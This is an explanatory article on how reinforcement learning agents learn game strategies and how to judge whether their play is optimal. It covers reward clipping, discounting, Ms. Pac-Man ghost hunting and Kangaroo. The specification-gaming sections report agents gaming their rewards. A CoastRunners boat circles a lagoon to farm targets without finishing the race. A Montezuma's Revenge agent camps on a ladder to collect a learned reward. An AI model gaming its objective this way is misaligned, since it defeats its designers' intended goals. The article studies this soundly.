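# Whether reinforcement learning agents find unprogrammed strategies in games, and how to tell whether they play optimally

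## Learned policies, rewards and the meaning of optimal play

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Games suit the method because they have a fixed set of controls and, usually, a score that can serve as the reward. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained agents of a single design on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agents received the screen image and the score, with no instructions on how to play, and on 29 of the games they passed 75% of a professional games tester's score. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel up one side of the wall and send the ball through to the back, where it destroyed bricks from behind.

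Nobody had written that tactic into the program. Whether the agent therefore found its own strategy, and whether that strategy is the best available, depends on how we define "unprogrammed" and "optimal". A very small game is enough to define both terms.

### A game with three rooms

An example game has three rooms in a row, called the Gate, the Hall and the Vault. The player starts at the Gate, where picking up a coin earns 4 points and ends the game. Walking on into the Hall earns nothing. From the Hall, the player can walk on into the Vault or back to the Gate, also for no points. In the Vault, opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game.

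The rooms are the states of this game, a state being a situation described fully enough to settle what each action can lead to. (A single Atari screen falls short of that, since a still picture does not show which way the ball is moving. Mnih and colleagues gave their agents the last four frames together.) The moves are the actions and the points are the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may include chance, such as taking the coin half the time. The return is the total reward from some point in the game onward, usually with later rewards discounted:

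G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the chest returns 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which beats the coin's 4. With γ = 0.5, the chest is worth only 2.5 from the Gate, so taking the coin is better. The two options are equal at about γ = 0.63. The rules of the game don't determine γ, so the designer has to choose it. Mnih and colleagues set it to 0.99. Even with γ this high, a reward half a minute away counted for only about 1% of its full value, because their agents made about fifteen decisions a second.

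### How trial and error changes a policy

The agent starts without the description above. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) point out in *Reinforcement Learning* that after each action the agent learns its reward and its new state, but not which action would have served it best in the long run. It has to work that out from experience, which it can do in several ways.

Value-based methods keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. In the best-known version, Q-learning, the agent revises the estimate after every move:

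Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets how far the estimate moves towards its target. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is one half. The first time the agent opens the chest, the estimate for opening it rises from 0 to 5. The next time it takes the same route, the estimate for walking on from the Hall rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. On the third trip, the estimate for walking on from the Gate rises above zero for the first time, to about 1.0. An agent that has also picked up the coin twice by then rates the coin at 3. If it always took the highest-rated action, it would keep taking the coin and never learn that the chest is worth more. Designers therefore make the agent explore, which in the simplest scheme means acting at random some of the time. The Atari agents began by acting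 entirely at random and, after the first million frames, acted at random one time in ten. Because Atari games have too many possible screens for a table of estimates, Mnih and colleagues used a neural network to produce the estimates, which they called a deep Q-network, or DQN.

A value-based agent has an implicit policy of taking whichever action it rates highest. Policy-gradient methods store the policy itself as a set of adjustable probabilities. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) contrasts value-based methods with the basic form of policy gradient, which uses observed play to estimate which small change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected return, then makes that change. Suppose an agent takes the coin half the time and otherwise walks to the chest, for an average return of 6.05. Walking to the chest returns 2.05 more than that average and taking the coin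 returns 2.05 less, so the update makes the agent more likely to walk on. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that for many common kinds of policy, these methods provably settle on a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves. This does not guarantee optimal play, because a much better policy may be a large adjustment away.

The third approach combines tree search with a learned network. Its best-known example is AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. Given a position, the network outputs an estimate of the final result and a probability for each move. A search then explores possible continuations, using the move probabilities to focus on promising lines and the result estimates to avoid playing each line to the end. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to how often the search examined each move, and its result estimate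 gets closer to the game's actual result. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better training targets. The training games come from self-play, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself.

### What the designers supplied

None of these update rules contains anything specific to coins, tunnels or traps. This is why people call some strategies unprogrammed, meaning that the agent learned them from the reward and no one coded, demonstrated or directly rewarded them. Designers always build something in, so applying this definition requires listing what they supplied.

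Mnih and colleagues report that they gave the Atari agents images, the score, the number of available actions (though not what each one does) and the count of remaining lives. They also chose the learning settings through informal trials on five games, including Breakout, and then used the same settings for the rest. Nobody coded the tunnel strategy in Breakout, but because people had adjusted the learning process using that game, a strategy from one of the other 44 games would be slightly stronger evidence.

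The Go programs differ in the same way. AlphaGo, which beat a human grandmaster, drew on human games, so a pattern in its play might be copied from them. AlphaGo Zero trained on no human data. AlphaZero, by Murphy's account, used no knowledge of its particular games beyond the design of its network, but it still needed the rules to search. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of how the game responds to moves. DeepMind's researchers described this line of work as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, and Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that such claims are overstated. He has a good case against the wording, since a tree search and a set of rules are substantial built-in knowledge. But neither contains an opening or a trap, so AlphaZero's strategies could still be unprogrammed even if it did not start from a blank slate.

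It helps to ask about one behaviour at a time. Suppose the designers of the three-room game worry that their agent will never get past the coin. They might add a bonus of 2 points for every entry into the Hall. It would then be odd to call entering the Hall a discovery, because they rewarded it directly. They might train the agent on recordings of a person walking to the chest, in which case the route is an imitation. Or they might use a curriculum, a planned sequence of training situations, and start the agent first in the Vault, then in the Hall and finally at the Gate. Nobody has shown the agent the route or rewarded the steps along it, but the order of training makes the route easy to find. The strategy is still unprogrammed by the definition, though less so than if the agent had found it by starting from the Gate.

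### When a policy is optimal

Two functions define "good play" precisely. The state value v_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s once and following π from then on. Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy. In Breakout, for example, the DQN agent's estimated state value was about 17 as it cleared the lowest bricks, rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through the wall, and passed 23 once the ball was behind it.

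An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds, for a stated game, reward and discount factor. Its state values, written v∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v∗(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The value of a state is the expected immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In a finite game with γ below 1, a policy is optimal when no single change of action, in any state, raises the expected return from that state, which means q_π(s, a) ≤ v_π(s) for every state and action.

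This example applies the test, with γ = 0.9, to a policy that takes the coin at the Gate, goes back from the Hall, and opens the chest if it is ever in the Vault. Its state values are 4 at the Gate, 3.6 in the Hall and 10 in the Vault. The table gives the action values under this policy and under the optimal one.

| State | Action | Coin-taking policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | take the coin | 4 | 4 |
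| Gate | walk on | 3.24 | 8.1 |
| Hall | go back | 3.6 | 7.29 |
| Hall | walk on | 9 | 9 |
| Vault | open the chest | 10 | 10 |

The coin-taking policy can be improved in the Hall, where walking on would return 9 instead of 3.6. With that change, the Hall is worth 9, so walking on from the Gate returns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than taking the coin does. Once the policy walks on from the Gate too, no further change improves it. This procedure is called policy iteration, and Kaelbling and colleagues state that the policy is guaranteed to be optimal once no improvement is possible.

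The words "in any state" matter because the coin-taking policy looks unbeatable when judged only by its return from the Gate. Changing only its move in the Hall makes no difference, because the agent never gets there. Changing only its move at the Gate makes the agent move back and forth between Gate and Hall for ever, for a return of zero. Making both changes doubles the return. An evaluator who tries one change at a time from the opening position could therefore approve a policy that earns half the maximum return.

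The test also requires the true action values. A value-based agent takes the action it rates highest, so it would always pass a test that used its own estimates, however wrong they were.

The optimality gap is the expected return of an optimal policy minus that of the policy being tested. Here, starting from the Gate, the gap is 8.1 − 4 = 4.1. A policy with a gap of zero can still choose bad actions in states that its own play never reaches. The gap describes a finished policy, whereas regret, a related measure, counts the reward an agent loses over its whole training by not playing optimally from the start.

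### Three meanings of "optimal"

So far "optimal" has meant best for the given reward, but which play is best also depends on how the rewards are added up. Kaelbling and colleagues constructed a game in which the player makes only one choice, among three actions at the start. If only the next five steps count, the first action is best, with 6 points against 0 for each of the others. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second is best, with 59.0 against 16.2 for the first and 58.5 for the third. The third is best by long-run average reward. Murphy shows a small corridor game with no discounting (γ = 1) in which every action in every state has the same optimal value, because the agent can always reach the goal later. Delay does not reduce the total reward in that game, so play that looks aimless may still be optimal.

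In games with opponents, optimal play can mean the best response to a particular opponent, which is the policy that scores highest against that opponent, or the policy with the best guaranteed result against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is to play paper every time, but that policy loses every round to someone who always plays scissors. Choosing among the three at random with equal chances is the game's only equilibrium, and it breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. If an agent trains against a fixed opponent, that opponent is in effect part of the game, and passing the Bellman test shows only that the agent has found a best response to it. Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the best guaranteed result. This second meaning is clearest in two-player games where one side's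 gain is the other's loss. With more players, or partly shared interests, a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case "optimal" has no single answer.

An optimal policy may not do what the designer wanted. With the earlier bonus of 2 points for entering the Hall and γ = 0.9, walking straight to the chest returns 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, while pacing between the Gate and the Hall for ever returns 2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + …, or about 10.53. The pacing policy passes the Bellman test and its optimality gap is zero, yet it never opens the chest. It is also an unprogrammed strategy, because nobody coded, demonstrated or directly rewarded the pacing itself. With a bonus of 1 point, walking to the chest returns more than pacing, 9.1 against about 5.26. Murphy gives a football example, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of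 trying to win.

Researchers do not always make clear which meaning of "optimal" they intend. Mnih and colleagues call the Breakout tunnel "the optimal strategy", but they compared their agent with earlier programs, random play and a human tester, none of which is known to play Breakout optimally. The agent also did not train on exactly the score they reported, because they clipped each reward to between −1 and 1. The tunnel may well be the best way to play Breakout, but showing this would require working out what earns reward and the most reward a player could get.

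## Working out which strategies the reward pays for

Before watching an agent play, an evaluator can often work out whether a strategy is worth learning. The evaluator adds up the reward from the strategy and compares it with what the agent could get in the same time by doing something else. The evaluator has to use the reward the agent trained on, which may differ a great deal from the score on the screen.

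### What ghosts are worth in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man the player moves through a maze eating pellets while four ghosts give chase, and touching a ghost costs a life. Eating one of the larger power pellets turns the ghosts blue for a short time, during which the player can eat them. Rohlfshagen, Liu and colleagues, in *Pac-Man Conquers Academia*, give the scoring for the original Pac-Man and describe Ms. Pac-Man as very similar. An ordinary pellet pays 10 points and a power pellet 50. The ghosts pay 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 if the player eats all four after one power pellet. A full run therefore pays

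50 + 200 + 400 + 800 + 1,600 = 3,050 points,

which is as much as 305 ordinary pellets. The original maze holds only 240, so one full run earns more than all of them together. (Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, put a Ms. Pac-Man pellet at 25 points. At that value the run is worth 122 pellets, which doesn't change the argument.)

The figure of 3,050 is a maximum, since the ghosts tend to stay edible for less time as Ms. Pac-Man goes on. Hunting also takes time that the player could spend eating pellets. If eating all four ghosts takes eight seconds, and the player could otherwise eat three pellets a second, hunting would earn 3,000 points and eating pellets 240. A player who wants points should therefore hunt, even if the hunt often ends after two or three ghosts.

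### Reward clipping

The 2015 Atari agents trained on clipped rewards instead of these points. Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative one as −1. Scores vary a great deal from game to game, and clipping made it easier to use the same learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that it could hurt performance, because a large reward then counts the same as a small one.

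Clipping greatly changes the sums for Ms. Pac-Man. The last row of the table uses the original Pac-Man maze, with 240 pellets and four power pellets, and leaves out bonus fruit.

| | Game points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pellet | 10 | 1 |
| Power pellet | 50 | 1 |
| Four ghosts | 3,000 | 4 |
| Full run | 3,050 | 5 |
| Full run, measured in ordinary pellets | 305 | 5 |
| Ghosts' share of all the reward in the maze | 82% | 6% |

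In the eight-second example, hunting now earns 4 and eating pellets earns 24. A single ghost justifies a detour of about a third of a second, the time it takes to eat one pellet. An agent that ignores distant ghosts may therefore be playing correctly for the reward it trained on, even though it seems to misunderstand the game. It still has reason to eat a ghost directly in its path, and to eat power pellets for safety. Mnih and colleagues ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life, so dying deprived the agent of all the reward it might have collected afterwards.

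Van Hasselt and colleagues say that clipping generally makes an agent optimise how often it receives rewards instead of their total. In Pong, clipping makes no difference, because every point is already worth 1 or −1. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, which helps to explain why agents trained on clipped rewards do well overall.

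### What happened when researchers removed clipping

If rewards are left unclipped, larger rewards produce larger errors and so larger changes to the network. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of these changes on 57 Atari games. Without clipping, the size varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced this factor to nearly ten thousand.

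Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the reward unchanged. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets, and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. When an unusually large reward arrives, μ and σ change, which would alter every prediction, including the accurate ones. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 10 and the network's output is 2, which means a prediction of 20 points. If σ rises to 100, the adjustment changes the output to 0.2, which still means 20 points. With Pop-Art, the changes to the network varied in size by a factor of less than 100.

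The researchers added Pop-Art to Double DQN, a later version of the 2015 agent, and compared the result with Double DQN trained on clipped rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent gave ghosts no priority over pellets and scored 2,711. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, as expected from the arithmetic, and scored 4,964. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of clipping, because Pop-Art also changes how the network learns. But a general improvement in learning would not by itself explain why the agent's priorities shifted towards ghosts. Across all 57 games, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32, and the median difference was close to zero.

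Later agents have handled the scale of rewards in several ways. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 Atari games at once. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the agent's median score was 110% with clipping and 101% without. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near 0% without it. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the usual method for unclipped Atari rewards then became target compression, in which the agent learns a compressed version of each action value. Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in 2020, used target compression.

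Compression keeps large rewards larger than small ones, but it can change which choice looks best when chance is involved. For example, an agent might choose between a certain 100 points and an even chance of 0 or 300. The gamble is worth more on average, 150 points against 100. If compression takes the square root of each reward, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble averages about 8.7. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the agent handled large rewards, even if its designers did not clip them.

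An agent can score badly even when the rewards favor the right strategy. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained A2C, a standard agent that learns both a policy and a value estimate, on the small game Catch, with every reward multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the best strategy was the same each time. The plain agent scored 0.99 at a scale of 1. At 1,000, it scored 0.002, while a version with Pop-Art scored 0.996. At 0.001, both versions stayed close to random play. The low scores were therefore failures of learning. Clipping rewards in Ms. Pac-Man is a different problem because it changes which strategy earns the most.

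### How discounting affects distant goals

Even an unclipped reward may be worth little if it is far in the future. The Atari agents make 15 decisions a second (one every four frames, at 60 frames a second), so discounting multiplies a reward t seconds away by the discount factor γ to the power 15t. The table shows what 1,000 points are worth now at the discount factor Mnih and colleagues used and at a higher one.

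| Delay | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 860 | 985 |
| 10 seconds | 221 | 861 |
| 30 seconds | 11 | 637 |
| 1 minute | 0.12 | 406 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its value and one a minute away for about 0.01%. Discounting also lowers the value of hunting ghosts, since the most valuable ghost comes last. If the agent catches the four ghosts after two, four, six and eight seconds, their 3,000 points are worth about 1,170 at the start of the hunt, still far more than the 140 for the pellets it could have eaten instead. With clipped rewards, the pellets are worth more, at 14 against 2 for the ghosts.

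The effect on clearing levels depends on what points the game gives along the way. In a game that gives 1,000 points for finishing a level after a minute, the bonus has a discounted value of 0.12 points at the start. A single 10-point pellet within reach is worth over eighty times as much. If there is nothing else to collect, an optimal policy still heads for the bonus, because any positive return is better than none. But a value-based agent would have to detect a difference of a fraction of a point between its options, which errors in its network's estimates could easily hide.

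Ms. Pac-Man is easier because every pellet gives some reward, and eating them all starts the next level. Near the end of a level, the next one is also close enough to matter. At three pellets a second, a full maze is worth about 20 in clipped reward to an agent just starting it. If the last pellet of the old maze is three seconds away, that pellet is worth about 0.6, and the new maze adds almost 13.

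Mnih and colleagues saw this pattern in Space Invaders, where the player shoots rows of descending aliens. Their agent predicted high returns for full and nearly empty screens, and lower returns for those in between. They attributed this to the agent having learned that finishing a screen brings a new one full of targets. An agent can therefore clear level after level without planning for the end of a level when it starts.

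In the aerial shooting game Time Pilot, a short horizon can make a sensible-looking strategy score worse. Shooting the mothership gives many points and moves the game on to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that their Pop-Art agent, which learned from unclipped rewards, did this quickly, while the agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's safer play scored more in the long run, 8,339 against 4,870. They attribute this partly to the discount factor, which limits both agents to rewards within "a dozen or so seconds". Removing clipping therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's objective matches the total score of a long game.

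### A boat that never finishes the race

So far the standard has been the score, but a game may also have a goal that its score doesn't measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

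A rough calculation could have revealed the risk beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lap takes ten seconds, each target counts as 1, and the agent discounts future rewards at the same rate as the Atari agents. Circling for ever is then worth about 3.9. A prize for finishing a minute later would have to be about 33,000 to match that, if the agent hit no targets on the way. This check is worth doing in any game with a repeatable reward, because the agent can collect that reward without limit but can finish only once.

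OpenAI reports that the agent scored more than is possible by completing the course normally. That is enough to explain why the agent didn't race, but it doesn't show that circling in the lagoon was the best possible strategy, since nobody ruled out a better circuit elsewhere.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the result to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. It treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping can change the optimal policy unless it is "potential-based", which means that the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′.

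The three-room game shows why this form is safe. A bonus of 2 points for each entry into the Hall made it optimal to pace back and forth forever. Suppose instead that Φ is 2 in the Hall and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Entering the Hall then adds 1.8 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 2. A trip in and out adds 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0 to the return, so the agent gains nothing by pacing. Walking to the chest still returns 8.1, and taking the coin still returns 4.

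The same problem can arise when the reward comes from a model trained to predict what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment with such a learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and locked doors. The agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because it could repeatedly collect the learned reward for being at the top. Anyone trying to predict this behaviour would have needed to look at the learned reward rather than the game's points.

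### Kangaroos that fight and do not climb

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. *OCAtari* (2023) describes the game as having two aims, scoring as many points as possible and rescuing the joey. An agent can succeed at one and fail at the other, because the kangaroo earns points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit as well as for reaching the joey.

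Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. They scored fairly high by human standards but didn't complete levels. The researchers then added a reward for progress towards the joey, given for moving in the right direction on each floor and for moving up. Agents with this reward completed the level, but they also had a reduced set of inputs and actions, so the reward was not the only change. A progress reward also gives agents both an incentive to climb and guidance along the route, so we can't tell from its success which of the two had been missing.

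The researchers' explanation is that punching monkeys earns more total reward than climbing. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that fighting led to scores 4.5 times higher than pursuing the goal in the game's manual. That ratio seems to be based on the scores that trained agents reached. If so, it doesn't show the most that either strategy could earn, and a better climber might narrow the gap or reverse it.

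Other results in *HackAtari* suggest that agents also had trouble learning to climb. The researchers made a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or falling coconuts, so there was nobody to fight. Agents trained in the original game with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, averaged 1,838 points there and 0 in the safe version. PPO agents trained from the start in the safe version, which had never had enemies to fight, also scored 0, as did random play, while human players averaged 12,200. These agents did not learn to climb even though climbing earned many points and they could not score by fighting instead. When Delfosse and colleagues also started the agent on a randomly chosen floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents did learn to reach it.

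Kangaroo thus seems hard for two reasons. Fighting earns a competing reward near the start, and the reward for rescue is too far away for an agent early in training to find by chance. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, still cite it as a game where agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the child. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) avoids the competition by training climbing and punching separately, with a reward of 20 for reaching certain positions on the climb and 1 for scoring with a punch.

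### Telling "not rewarded" from "not learned"

When an agent lacks a strategy that people expected, these checks help to find the reason:

1. Write down the reward the agent trained on, including any clipping, compression or added bonuses, the discount factor, and the events that end an episode.
2. Under that reward, estimate the return of the missing strategy and of the agent's actual play, starting from the same situation. If the missing strategy returns less, the agent is right to leave it out.
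3. If it returns more, find out whether the agent ever collected the reward for it during training. When random play never earns that reward, the agent may not have either.
4. Make the strategy easier to find without changing what it pays, by starting the agent closer to the goal or adding a potential-based bonus. If the agent then learns the strategy and keeps using it from the normal start, the obstacle was learning.
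5. Change what the strategy pays and train again. *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable version of the Atari games, has a Kangaroo variant that penalises punching monkeys and another that removes them. The penalty is the cleaner test of the reward, because removing the monkeys also makes the climb safer.

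## Items, levels and bugs that agents found in single-player games

Adding up rewards shows which strategies they favour, but someone has to watch the agent play to find out which ones it learned, and preferably count how often it uses them. The cases below date from 2006 to 2018, so they don't show what newer agents can find. They also differ in how much the designers supplied and in whether anyone recorded how often the behaviour occurred.

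### Breakout and Seaquest

Mnih and colleagues presented the Breakout tunnel as a fairly long-term strategy that their agent had discovered, and they published a video of its play at different stages of training. They tested the agent on 30 episodes of each game but didn't report in the paper's main text how many Breakout episodes included a tunnel. The claim therefore rests on their own observations, and other researchers later tested it.

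In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) saw a similar tactic in an agent trained by a very different method, an evolution strategy. Training starts from a neural network with random settings. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the network, changes each copy's settings slightly at random, and plays one game with each. A weighted average of the 50 best-scoring copies becomes the network for the next round. The method never estimates the value of an action, and the researchers describe it as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

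Their best Breakout agent made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, but the same network could lose within a few points if the game began slightly differently. Its average over 30 games was 105.7 points, with a standard deviation of 158. Since a Breakout score can't be negative, such a wide spread means that a few very good games accounted for much of the average. An agent can therefore produce the tactic in one game without being able to do so reliably. Two very different methods led to the same tactic, which suggests that the game's scoring strongly favours it.

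In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies and must surface for oxygen. Mnih and colleagues plotted how their agent's average score and value estimates changed during training, but the main text doesn't describe how the agent played. Relative to the human tester, Seaquest was the agent's ninth-worst result among the 49 games. These results don't show which strategy the agent used.

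In Seaquest, most of the agents trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues dived to the bottom and fired left and right, occasionally hitting something, until they ran out of oxygen. This strategy scores far more than random play and takes very little skill, so the researchers think that evolution strategies find it early and then have trouble getting away from it.

### Three ways to build a Ms. Pac-Man player

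Ms. Pac-Man is a better test of higher-level behaviour because hunting ghosts takes several steps, including a switch from fleeing to chasing. A skilled player also lures the ghosts close together before eating a power pellet.

Three groups built agents that could have learned this, and gave them different amounts of help, which the table lists. *Learning to Play Using Low-Complexity Rule-Based Policies* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2007) describes an agent that assembled a policy from hand-written parts. *Analysis of Agent Expertise in Ms. Pac-Man using Value-of-Information-based Policies* (Sledge and Príncipe, 2017) measures how an agent's play changed over thousands of games. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) divides the reward among many small learners.

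| | Szita and Lőrincz | Sledge and Príncipe | van Seijen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | open-source clone, first level only | arcade version | Atari 2600 version |
| Information | ten measurements, such as the distance to the nearest edible ghost | 18 features, such as whether the nearest ghost is edible | the position of every object, and which maze is in play |
| Actions | turning behaviours such as "chase the nearest edible ghost" on or off | moving in a direction | moving in a direction |
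| Changes to the score | none | ghosts pay four times as much; −1 per move; −500 for touching a dangerous ghost | −1,000 for touching a dangerous ghost; a hand-set weight for each type of object |

Because the three groups used different versions of the game, their scores are not comparable with one another.

### Choosing among hand-written rules

A policy in Szita and Lőrincz's system is a short list of if-then rules, ranked by priority. For example, one rule makes the agent chase the nearest edible ghost whenever there is one. To find a good list, the program drew 1,000 lists at random, played three games with each and kept the best 50. It then made the rules in those 50 lists more likely to be drawn in the next round. After 50 rounds, the probabilities of drawing each rule had settled close to 0 or 1.

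When the program chose from 42 rules that the researchers had written, the resulting policies averaged 8,186 points over 500 test games. Five non-experts who had played similar games before averaged 8,064. A complete policy that the researchers wrote by hand averaged 7,547.

These scores show that the agents hunted ghosts. In this version, all the dots and power dots on the level are worth 1,900 points in total, and a fruit is worth only 100. Roughly 6,300 of the 8,186 points must therefore have come from ghosts, more than half of the 12,000 available from them.

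The researchers supplied most of this strategy, including the chasing behaviour and a rule for when to use it. The program selected that rule and ranked it against others, such as fleeing from a ghost that comes too close. The program had less help in a second experiment, where the rules were random combinations of conditions and behaviours. The policies then averaged 6,382 points, and the best of them still chased edible ghosts, so the program had discovered when to use the chasing behaviour it was given.

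None of the agents learned to lure the ghosts together. Szita and Lőrincz's *Low-Complexity Modular Policies*, an earlier version of the work, attributes this to the agent's limited information, since it could not tell how scattered the ghosts were. The best single game reached 13,900 points, the maximum for the level without fruit, which requires eating all four ghosts after every power dot. The paper therefore overstates the agents' limits when it says they could not eat all four after one power dot.

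The explanation also looks incomplete. For the 2007 version, the researchers added a measure of how scattered the ghosts were (the length of the shortest route that reaches all four) and a rule for staying away from power dots when that route is long. Luring still did not appear. The agent had no behaviour for gathering ghosts, so it would have had to produce one by combining others.

As Szita and Lőrincz used only the first level, their results can't show whether the agents would have gone on clearing levels.

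### How hunting developed over training

Sledge and Príncipe's agent had no built-in chasing behaviour. It learned a table of action values by Q-learning, and the researchers controlled its exploration with a setting they call policy complexity. At higher settings, the agent distinguishes more situations and takes more risks instead of repeating what has worked so far. The researchers ran 25 independent trials of 12,000 games.

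The agents learned skills in a regular order. They learned to eat pellets and avoid ghosts within about 500 to 1,000 games. Agents with a moderate or high setting began to seek fruit after 3,000 to 4,500 games and to hunt ghosts after 7,000 to 9,500. According to the researchers, hunting started by accident, when edible ghosts trapped the agent and it ate them instead of dying.

The researchers measured these changes, so their evidence is stronger than a description of a few games. The table shows averages for the high setting.

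| Games played so far | Ghosts eaten per power pellet | Distance travelled to the first edible ghost (cells) | Levels cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3,000 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 1.09 | 1.92 | 3.04 |
| 6,001 to 9,000 | 1.36 | 6.19 | 4.72 |
| 9,001 to 12,000 | 1.64 | 11.27 | 6.87 |

The distances are better evidence of hunting than the number of ghosts eaten. Between games 3,001 and 6,000, the agent already ate about one ghost per power pellet, but it travelled less than two cells to reach the first, so it was mostly eating ghosts that happened to be close. By the end, it travelled 11 cells to catch one.

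The agent was still far from perfect. Under the game's normal scoring, an average of 1.64 ghosts per power pellet is worth between 456 points, if the agent always ate one or two, and 1,230, if it ate either all four or none. Eating all four every time would score 3,000.

Agents did not need to hunt ghosts to clear levels. Those with the low setting chased ghosts for only 0.24 cells on average in the last 3,000 games, yet they cleared 5.64 levels per game just by eating pellets.

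The researchers state that agents with the high setting also lured ghosts towards power pellets. They don't report how often, and none of their measurements would distinguish luring from eating a power pellet when ghosts happen to be near. They do have some evidence that the agents took the time limit on hunting into account. When trained without the feature that shows how long a power pellet will last, agents with the higher settings chased ghosts until the effect wore off, and other ghosts often trapped them.

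Nobody programmed the agents to chase ghosts, but the researchers quadrupled the points for eating ghosts to encourage agents to switch between fleeing and chasing. They also supplied features for the facts a hunter needs. These aids were not enough by themselves, because agents that had the same rewards and features but used either of two standard exploration methods avoided all ghosts, including edible ones. One weakness of this comparison is that, in the runs of one standard method for which the researchers tabulated scores, the agents were still moving at random at least 30% of the time when training ended. That is a serious handicap in a game where one wrong turn can lose a life. When the researchers reduced random moves to one in twenty, the agents learned to eat pellets and avoid ghosts almost as quickly as the main agents, but the researchers don't say separately whether they hunted.

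### Splitting the reward among many learners

Van Seijen and colleagues started from the idea that the value of a whole Ms. Pac-Man position is hard to learn because it depends on more than 150 objects at once. Their Hybrid Reward Architecture splits the reward into parts that add up to the original:

R(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + R₂(s, a, s′) + … + Rₙ(s, a, s′)

A separate learner estimates action values for each part, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

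Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Each learner has an easier problem than the whole agent, since the value of one pellet depends mainly on where the player and that pellet are. But because each learner behaves as if its own object were the only thing that mattered, the total generally isn't the true optimal action value. The researchers accept that the agent will play well rather than optimally.

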